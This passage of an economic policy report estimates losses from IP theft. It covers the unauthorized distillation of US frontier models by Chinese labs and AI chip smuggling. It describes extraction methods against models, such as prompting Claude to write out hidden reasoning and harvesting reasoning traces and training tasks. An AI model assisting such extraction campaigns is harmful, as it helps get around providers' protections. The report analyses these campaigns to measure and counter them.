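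USITC estimated that Chinese infringement cost these companies $48.2 billion in 2009, with an 80 percent interval of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. The range is wide because many companies couldn't calculate their losses. Companies also spent an estimated $4.8 billion dealing with infringement.

The breakdown is more informative than the total:

| Type of infringement | Estimated loss, 2009 |
|---|---|
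| Copyright | $23.7 billion |
| Trademark | $6.1 billion |
| Patent | $1.3 billion |
| Trade secrets | $1.1 billion |
| Unspecified | $16.0 billion |

These results are far below the IP Commission's estimate. If China accounts for half of all trade secret theft, its share of the Commission's low figure would be $90 billion a year. The companies reported $1.1 billion. Even if all their unspecified losses came from stolen secrets, the survey total would be only $17.1 billion. The survey is probably too low for trade secrets, because companies can't report thefts they haven't noticed. But for the Commission's figure to be right, companies must have missed or left out more than four-fifths of their losses.

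Surveys also tend to measure the wrong quantity. About $36.6 billion of the $48.2 billion was lost sales, which exceed lost profit. USITC's own simulation shows how much changes in sales and national welfare can differ. If China protected IP as well as the United States does, American exports to China and sales by American-owned affiliates there would rise by an estimated $107 billion. The affiliates' profits would rise by only $3.5 billion and, with employment held fixed, US economic welfare would rise by $6.7 billion. The IP Commission's 2013 summary of the study includes the $107 billion estimate but not the $6.7 billion one.

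For distillation, a survey is more practical than it was for the USITC, because only a handful of American companies build frontier models. They know which customers left and what those customers had been paying. They also have an interest in reporting large losses, so an analyst should ask for account records and profit margins rather than a single estimate of damage. The developers can't report what their former customers gained by switching, so the analyst needs another source for that.

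### Replacement cost

Replacement cost is a shortcut that uses a developer's research spending to estimate its loss from theft. If a rival copies a model that cost $1 billion to develop, the estimated loss is $1 billion. CREATe and PwC used a version of this method when they made research spending their "core proxy" for the value of trade secrets.

A developer whose model is copied may lose future profit, and research spending does not measure that loss. The developer had already spent the $1 billion before anyone copied the model. If the copy takes $50 million in profit from the developer over the model's life, the loss is $50 million, whether the research cost $1 billion or $10 million. The loss could therefore exceed the research spending if the model was cheap to develop and very lucrative.

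The method has two further faults in this setting. If six companies distill a model that cost $1 billion to research, counting the full research cost for each gives a loss of $6 billion. Distillation also copies only some of a model's abilities, so even a single copier doesn't get everything the research produced. The method gives absurd results when applied to a whole economy. Ciuriak and Ptashkina observe that if research spending, about 1.8 percent of world GDP, measures the value of the secrets companies create each year, then theft of up to 3 percent of GDP would mean that thieves take more than companies create.

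Replacement cost can instead help estimate how much the copier saved. The September 2026 advisory made a similar point about DeepSeek's reported training cost. But the victim's budget is usually higher than the copier's savings, because without copying, the copier might have found a cheaper way to the same result, settled for a weaker model, or given up. A company that could never have done the research hasn't saved the cost of doing it.

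### Stock-market reactions

An event study uses the change in a company's share price to estimate what a piece of news cost it. The analyst first works out how the shares normally move with the market, and then calculates the abnormal return on the day of the news:

AR = R − (α + βR<sub>m</sub>)

R is the return on the company's shares, and R<sub>m</sub> is the return on the whole market. α is the shares' usual drift, and β is how strongly they follow the market. Multiplying AR by the company's value before the news gives the estimated cost.

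DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on January 27, and the company lost about $590 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The S&P 500 index fell about 1.5 percent the same day. If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the market and have no daily drift, the market explains 3 points of the fall, which leaves an abnormal return of −14 percent, or about $490 billion. This correction may remove too much, since worry about R1 caused a good part of the market's fall.

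Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent the next day. They fell again in the spring, when investors were worried about tariffs, but by June they were back above their price before the January drop. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. The recovery makes it hard to treat $590 billion as a lasting loss, though it doesn't prove that investors were wrong in January, because plenty of other news came out in between.

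More importantly, the fall in Nvidia's value doesn't measure the cost of distillation. DeepSeek is accused of distilling models from OpenAI and other developers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. Investors sold Nvidia because R1 suggested that good models might need fewer chips. They would have had the same reason to sell if DeepSeek had built R1 entirely through its own engineering. Shares in Apple and Meta rose that day, which fits the idea that cheaper AI helps companies that use it. For the country as a whole, those gains offset some of Nvidia's loss.

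A fall in market value is also a lump sum covering losses in all future years. At a 10 percent discount rate, $590 billion is equivalent to losing $59 billion a year forever, so adding it to a table of annual losses would overstate the annual loss tenfold.

Event studies work best when a listed company reveals a specific theft on a known date and nothing else important happens that day. Share prices also react to new export controls, but that reaction should be counted among the costs of the controls.

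### What East Germany gained from spying

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) draws on the thief's own records, which other researchers lacked. East Germany's foreign intelligence service logged the scientific and technical material that its informants in the West delivered, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. The setting resembles the present one in that Western governments had restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany came to rely on espionage to keep up.

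The working-paper version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data and design in detail. The database holds 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Intelligence officers assigned keywords to each item when it arrived. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. Computers and electronics accounted for the most items, about 100,000.

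They then measured total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a sector gets from a given amount of labor and capital, in both countries from 1970 to 1989. In simplified form, they estimated:

Change in log(West German TFP / East German TFP) = *b* × earlier espionage + controls + error

If *b* is negative, East Germany caught up faster, or fell behind more slowly, in sectors where its spies had delivered more. The controls include the initial gap and each country's patent applications, which stand in for its own research.

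The basic estimate could be biased if spies concentrated on sectors where the productivity gap was going to change anyway. Glitz and Meyersson addressed this in two ways. First, they used only material from informants who were already in place at the beginning of the period, before anyone could know which sectors would do well. Second, they used the sudden loss of informants, which cut off the flow of information for reasons that probably had little to do with productivity. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the basic estimate. They also compared West Germany with other developed countries, whose productivity East German espionage should not have affected, and found no effect.

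The published study's main result is that, without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German TFP would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper estimated that West German TFP was 189 percent higher than East German TFP in 1989, which puts East German TFP at about 35 percent of the West German level. A 13.3 percent reduction would lower that to 30 percent.

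The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The working paper estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider, at about 195 percent, which lowers the ratio by only 2 percent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, cites another 2017 version in which East German productivity would have been 10.3 percent lower. ITIF (2020) also reports that a program costing €11 million produced gains of €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. That return helps explain why governments spy, but the gains went to East Germany and don't measure what West Germany lost.

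West Germany may have lost very little from East German espionage. Glitz and Meyersson found no effect on West German productivity, and the two economies competed in few markets. Chinese and American AI developers sell to many of the same customers, so a similar gain for Chinese developers could cost American developers much more.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina treat the East German result as an upper limit on what countries are likely to gain from espionage, because East Germany had unusual industrial skill and a large technology gap to close. That limit may not hold for AI, because Glitz and Meyersson found the largest returns in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier, and leading Chinese labs are close to the American one.

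A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit from East Germany's espionage, so a distillation campaign's 16 million exchanges may be a poor measure of its effect. Espionage also crowded out some of the country's own research, so a copier's net gain can be smaller than the value of what it took.

### Matching the method to the question

An analyst could adapt the East German design to distillation by comparing skills that a lab copied heavily with skills that it copied little. For the other parts of an estimate, the choice of method depends on the question:

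| Question | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How much profit did known victims lose? | Company survey, using account records and margins | Misses undetected copying, and victims may exaggerate |
| How much did investors think a disclosed theft would cost a listed company? | Stock-market reaction | Captures all the news that day, as a lump sum |
| What is the most a copier could have saved on research? | Replacement cost | Does not measure the victim's loss |
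| How much did copying improve the copier's technology? | Econometric comparison across sectors or skills | Needs detailed records of what the copier took |
| Which studies exist, and which number drives the total? | Compilation | Inherits the errors of its largest component |
| Could the loss be large, when no direct data exist? | Proxy ratio | Can be wrong by a factor of a hundred and does not respond to enforcement |

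## Measuring what distillation gives a rival

Providers can count the exchanges that a rival copied, but the loss depends on how much better the rival's model became or how much sooner it was ready. An analyst must convert exchanges into tokens (the word fragments that models process), tokens into capability, and capability into months gained. The first step takes only rough arithmetic. Nobody outside the Chinese labs has measured how much capability the tokens added, so any estimate in months depends on small experiments and judgment.

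### How much the labs copied

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 were split very unevenly among three labs. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is an average of about 640,000 a day.

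Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, converted the February figure into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and got 150 billion to 400 billion. Applying the same assumption to each company, including Alibaba, gives:

| Company | Reported exchanges | Tokens | Main targets |
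|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |

The token figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because Anthropic has not published the length of the exchanges. In coding work, an exchange is often one step of a longer task and repeats much of the earlier text, so the same text may be counted many times. Labs also discard much of what they collect.

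For comparison, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that these contain roughly 4 billion tokens, while CNAS cites Epoch AI for a figure of 6.4 billion. Lambert's range is 23 to 100 times as large as R1's dataset. CNAS overstates the gap when it says that even a third of the total would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude", since a third is 8 to 33 times as large. The labs' shares also differed. DeepSeek collected less data from Claude than it had used to fine-tune R1, and Lambert expected that data to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

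R1's dataset is also small by later standards. Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, used about 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning, and Lambert thinks ten times that would be reasonable. MiniMax may therefore have collected enough for a complete fine-tuning dataset, and Alibaba may have collected more than enough.

Anthropic's counts are lower bounds because they leave out campaigns it missed and nearly all copying of other developers' models. Google's threat intelligence group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory alleges that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Developers may also see little of the traffic that reaches their models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, because the cloud companies promise their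 customers privacy.

The counts can also be too high. Resellers mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so an analyst can't assume that every exchange through a suspicious account was used to train a model. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), makes a similar point about resellers and warns that nobody has independently verified the providers' counts. It also notes that the counts cover different periods. Anthropic gave no dates for the three earlier campaigns, so an analyst can't tell whether Alibaba copied faster than MiniMax.

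### Four uses of copied output

Developers train a model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous dataset (pre-training), then imitates good worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and then goes through reinforcement learning. CNAS describes four ways of using a stronger model's output in these stages, and a token of that output is worth much more in some than in others.

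*Synthetic data* is new training examples that the stronger model writes on request. It helps most when the student is weak at a skill. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A rival could collect suitable problems, get a frontier model's answers and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. Distillers can also ask for the problems themselves, which are often the hardest part to get. Anthropic says some labs wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

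*Reasoning traces* are the step-by-step working behind an answer. Lambert thinks fine-tuning data would be very hard to train on without them, so they are probably worth more per token than bare answers. American developers usually hide them, but distillers try to get them anyway. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out. Such a reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

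*Data cleaning* uses the stronger model to remove duplicates, errors and poor writing from material the distiller already has. It processes many tokens to produce a few good ones. Many models can do it, so losing access to any one of them should do a lab little harm.

*Grading* uses the stronger model to judge the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Its value depends on how hard the answers are to check. CNAS notes that verifying 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, but judging whether a large program still works after being converted to another programming language takes a great deal. Since a grade may be only a few words long, token counts could understate its value. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models this way at scale, because it would cost too much and model-written grades are messy to train on. DeepSeek did ask Claude to grade answers, but its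 whole campaign involved only 150,000 exchanges.

### What experiments show

The best public numbers come from DeepSeek, which used R1 as the teacher for several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
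|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. Epoch AI also compared the students with ordinary models and found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for the same score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Because the savings vary so much between the two tests, neither is a safe guide to general ability.

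DeepSeek's R1 paper makes a closer comparison between two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one fine-tuned on R1's outputs and the other trained by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. The distilled version scored higher on AIME (72.6 percent to 47.0), MATH (94.3 to 91.6) and GPQA (62.1 to 55.0). So distillation can beat a lab's own reinforcement learning when the student is small and the teacher is much stronger. But a leading Chinese lab in 2026 trains a far larger model, which starts much closer to its teacher in ability and goes through reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show how much of distillation's advantage would remain in that case.

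Older evidence is less favorable to copying. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters at first thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models closed little or none of the gap on tests of skills that the copied data did not cover well. The experiment came before reasoning models and used about a thousandth of the tokens in the low end of Lambert's range. The result is still relevant because distilled models can do well on the skills their makers targeted and poorly elsewhere. Epoch AI sees the same weakness in OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which OpenAI distills from its own flagships and which often do worse at recalling facts.

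For broader ability, Epoch AI relies on two loose comparisons. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. In the second comparison, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the mini model probably has several times fewer parameters. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of broad ability by several times, though probably not by ten times. The tenfold threshold matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

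Choosing a stronger teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student, either. According to Lambert, the teams that built Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models. The best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. If this holds for Chinese labs, the newest American model may add less to their training than its benchmark scores suggest.

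### The case that distillation matters a lot

In the September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, the three agencies put distillation at "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic says only that the labs' advances depend on it "in significant part". Neither the published accounts of the advisory nor Anthropic's disclosure includes a measurement of distillation's effect.

CNAS takes the companies' behavior as evidence that distillation helps them. They are competent firms in a very competitive market, and they went to great trouble to get the data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. CNAS thinks doing all this without benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error".

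That is good evidence that the data had some value, but it sets only a low minimum for that value. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million. CNAS estimates that a frontier-scale training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a lab would pay $6 million for data that improved such a run by only a few percent.

CNAS also cites Chinese researchers, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". It adds that China has no large equivalent of American firms such as Scale AI, which pay experts to write training data, and that Chinese labs may depend on distillation instead.

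A modest gain early in training could also compound into a larger one later. A student model that starts reinforcement learning with better fine-tuning can solve more of the problems, so it learns from solving harder ones, and its solutions can be used to pre-train the next model.

### The case that it matters less

Skeptics answer mainly by pointing to reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes copied data as a way to start reinforcement learning. The larger gains come afterwards and require the model to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace this practice. The usual bottlenecks are varied practice tasks, reliable graders and good engineering, which a lab has to develop itself.

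DeepSeek had already shown that a lab can skip the initial training on copied examples. Before finishing R1, it trained a version from a base model using reinforcement learning alone. That model was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it could reason. Chinese labs could also hire Chinese experts to write examples. The Zyphra researcher suspects that they haven't done so on a large scale because copying is far cheaper, and says that Zyphra distills for the same reason.

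The lack of a Chinese data industry is weak evidence of dependence, because companies don't build an industry to produce something they can get for almost nothing. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies with their own data.

Lambert falls between these two camps, closer to the skeptics. In February he wrote that what MiniMax extracted could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but he did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities at those stages. He has since argued that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He also doubts that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model that summer, contributed anything to Moonshot's Kimi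 K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2, because it came out too late.

Lambert and Zyphra have a stake in this debate, as Anthropic does, because Lambert builds open models partly from other models' outputs and Zyphra also distills. The skeptics seem to have the stronger technical argument, since CNAS and Anthropic offer no evidence that copied data can replace a lab's own reinforcement learning. But their argument is weakest when American models grade a student model's attempts at hard-to-check tasks, because good graders are one of the bottlenecks the skeptics name.

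### How far behind the Chinese models are

The capability gap is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually in months. It limits what distillation can plausibly have achieved, though it varies a good deal with the test. Three calculations for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, show how much:

| Index | How far Kimi K3 trailed the best public American models |
|---|---|
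| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 4.4–5.3 months |

The top and bottom rows come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and the middle row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). All three are based on when an American model first reached the same score. The Intelligence Index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese labs do well. The ECI estimates a single underlying ability from many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty, so it is probably the better guide to general capability. The ECI figure for Kimi K3 was preliminary.

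A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. It is usually longer than a backward-looking gap. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users only. scaling01 projected that Moonshot or Z.AI would match the model almost nine months after its release, with an uncertainty range of 6.6 to 12.5 months.

The most recent overall estimate of the gap is Raschka's, for December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337 on the Progress Index, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude unreleased models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

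The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). General coding ability is therefore an imperfect guide to the skills that matter most for security.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown by 29 days because Moonshot had released nothing better. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model. If distillation shortens the gap by only a month or two, its effect is no larger than this ordinary movement.

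### Why a shrinking gap doesn't settle the dispute

Distillation alone doesn't explain the changes in the gap well. In SCSP's approximate readings of the ECI, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. The agencies date the organized campaigns from late 2024, so the lead grew for most of a year while the copying went on. That doesn't show that copying failed, because the lead might have grown more without it.

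On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025. scaling01 lists distillation among the possible reasons. But progress is also easier for followers once leaders have shown what works, and labs can train specifically for well-known tests. Picking out the two fastest Chinese labs also exaggerates the trend.

The pattern across skills is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science, mathematics and coding, and lag on abstract puzzles such as the ARC-AGI benchmark. CNAS acknowledges that distillation would produce this pattern, but so would Chinese labs choosing to use scarce compute on the most useful skills.

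tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, list smuggled compute, purchased training tasks, espionage and returning researchers alongside distillation as American resources that help Chinese labs. They consider distillation's influence "plausibly significant", but the overall gap reflects all of these resources as well as Chinese labs' own work.

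The evidence lacks a direct experiment, which CNAS describes as training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also become outdated quickly as distillers change their methods.

Even that experiment would need a third run to estimate an avoidable loss, with the copied data replaced by the best lawful substitute. A lab that lost access to Claude would get training data from an open-weight model, its own earlier models or paid experts instead. The gain from unauthorized distillation is the difference between training with the copied data and training with the best of these substitutes. Comparing copied data with no such data overstates that gain.

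Smaller versions are affordable. A research group could take an open base model at several sizes, fine-tune copies of it on data from a closed frontier model or from an open one, and put every copy through the same reinforcement learning. It would then compare the scores after the final stage, since an early advantage may disappear by then. To express the result in months:

Months gained = difference in score ÷ frontier progress per month

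Raschka's figures suggest that the frontier rose about 45 points on the Progress Index in the 177 days to December 3, or roughly 8 points a month. A student model that scored 16 points higher because of the copied data would have gained about two months.

Existing records could also help measure the effect of copying. For instance, Moonshot copied computer vision answers from Claude, while Anthropic's account of MiniMax's campaign mentions only coding and tool use. If copying matters a lot, Moonshot's vision scores should have improved more than MiniMax's, relative to their coding scores. This test could overstate the effect, because a lab probably also works hardest on its own to improve the skills it copies.

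### A range in months

None of these sources gives the effect of distillation in months, so any such figure is a judgment. A defensible estimate is that unauthorized distillation lets a leading Chinese lab reach a given level of capability zero to six months sooner, most likely one to three. That is the extra time the lab would need if it lost unauthorized access to American models and everything else stayed the same.

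Distillation may save a rival no time, because a lab with strong reinforcement learning can create its own starting data, as DeepSeek did. Without distillation, such a lab might finish on the same date by spending a little more on compute or experts.

The six-month figure comes from how far the substitute teacher models lag behind the frontier. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind, and the best American one about six. If a student's progress depended entirely on its teacher, switching to one of these models would set it back three to six months. Moonshot's delay would be nearer six months, since the best open-weight model is its own. Reinforcement learning supplies much of a student's final performance, so the real delay should be shorter.

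Epoch AI's guess about compute gives a similar upper limit. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor *k*, and the frontier's effective compute (hardware and better methods combined) grows by a factor *g* each year, then:

Months gained = 12 × log *k* ÷ log *g*

Assuming tenfold annual growth, a threefold saving equals 5.7 months of growth. This estimate compares distillation with no distillation, so it too should overstate the gain. A sixfold saving would equal 9.3 months, but sixfold was the upper limit for Olmo 3's whole recipe.

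The gain could exceed six months if enforcement stopped every Chinese lab at once. Some of the open-weight models that would serve as substitutes probably got part of their ability from distillation, so they would fall behind too. The gain is also likely to be larger for coding agents, which the labs targeted most heavily.

A gain of two months keeps the lab two months closer to the frontier for as long as the copying continues. It adds another two months each year only if the advantage compounds.

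The evidence for this range is weak. It consists of experiments with small models, one tentative estimate of compute savings, and the opinions of people with a stake in the answer. The most likely part of the range, one to three months, has the weakest support because it depends on Lambert and the Zyphra researcher being right that copied data matters mainly at the start of a long process. An analyst pricing the loss should run the calculation at zero, two and six months.

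## Measuring how much controlled computing power gets through

Most estimates of diverted chips start with the cases prosecutors and journalists have found and add a guess for the rest. The most thorough, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median is about as much compute as xAI had at the time.

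### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total. In the first, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers (141,000 H100-equivalents) to a front company that was redirecting them to China. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers and had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them (111,000 H100-equivalents).

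Some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI first reduced these figures. It assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers arrived, that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did, and that the reporting is about 80 percent accurate overall. It then divided by the detection rate, which is the share of all diversion that has come to light. Its median for that rate is about 25 percent. Taking the middle of each range gives roughly this:

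- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 = 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = 56,000
- Smaller cases: 30,000
- After the discount for accuracy: 192,000 × 0.8 = 154,000
- After allowing for undetected diversion: 154,000 ÷ 0.25 = 616,000

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times, and got a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate accounts for most of that range. The last line above would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 190,000 at 80 percent.

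The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That seems right, but an analyst can't use it to choose between 15 percent and 50 percent.

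Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate for both years combined was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The headline figure is a weighted average of random draws from the two estimates. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. The estimates overlap to some extent, since the smuggled servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 may include some of the Super Micro ones. A range of 200,000 to 2 million is probably safer.

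Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which it describes as roughly a third of China's compute. It also says the alleged diversions equal about a quarter of what China bought lawfully or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of lawful and domestic supply. Together, these figures put the smuggled share at 35 percent. The share would be about 20 percent at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57 percent at the high end.

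### Earlier estimates

Early estimates of chip smuggling into China were far lower than later ones. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for IAPS, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated that hundreds of chips were smuggled in 2023. They forecast 5,500 for 2025 if smugglers aimed for large quantities and governments took no new countermeasures. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, built on the CNAS figure and added an estimate for 2025.

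| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird (forecast) | 2025 | 5,500 chips | 150–200,000 |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025 alone, about 50 times Grunewald and Aird's 2023 forecast and above the top of its range. They had relied partly on a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks. But in one of their two scenarios, real cloud companies in third countries act as fronts, buying chips in bulk and shipping most of them to China, and US officials suspect Megaspeed of something similar.

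The three later estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI adapted part of CNAS's method. All three also depend on which cases have become public. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro case became public. Another case of that size could change the estimates just as much.

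Some of the remaining difference comes from converting chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI takes about a third of them to be older A100s, each with less than a third of an H100's computing power, so its total is 103,000.

### Trade records, new cases and prices

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. China doesn't prohibit the sale of these chips, which may be why importers declare them on arrival. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 190,000 H100-equivalents through one country, based on the roughly $17,000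 per H100-equivalent in the two largest cases. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as the two countries classifying goods differently.

Individual shipments rarely appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. Seizures are small too. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted AI servers worth $12.2 million that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Each figure is less than half a percent of the trade gap, so adding up detected shipments would badly understate diversion.

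News since April supports both lower and higher estimates. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Excluding Megaspeed lowers the rough calculation above from 616,000 to about 435,000. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion. That is more chips than in all the cases Epoch AI lists, though no outsider knows how much the two overlap.

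The Super Micro case has also grown. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors charged a Chinese electronics executive who they say worked on behalf of Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The defendants allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone to China, where some customers had military ties, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Epoch AI had treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so its list counts servers twice if they appear in both.

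Physical limits help test such allegations. The Bangkok company that reportedly received the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity to run them, Grunewald notes, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. That makes it hard to believe most of the servers stayed in Thailand.

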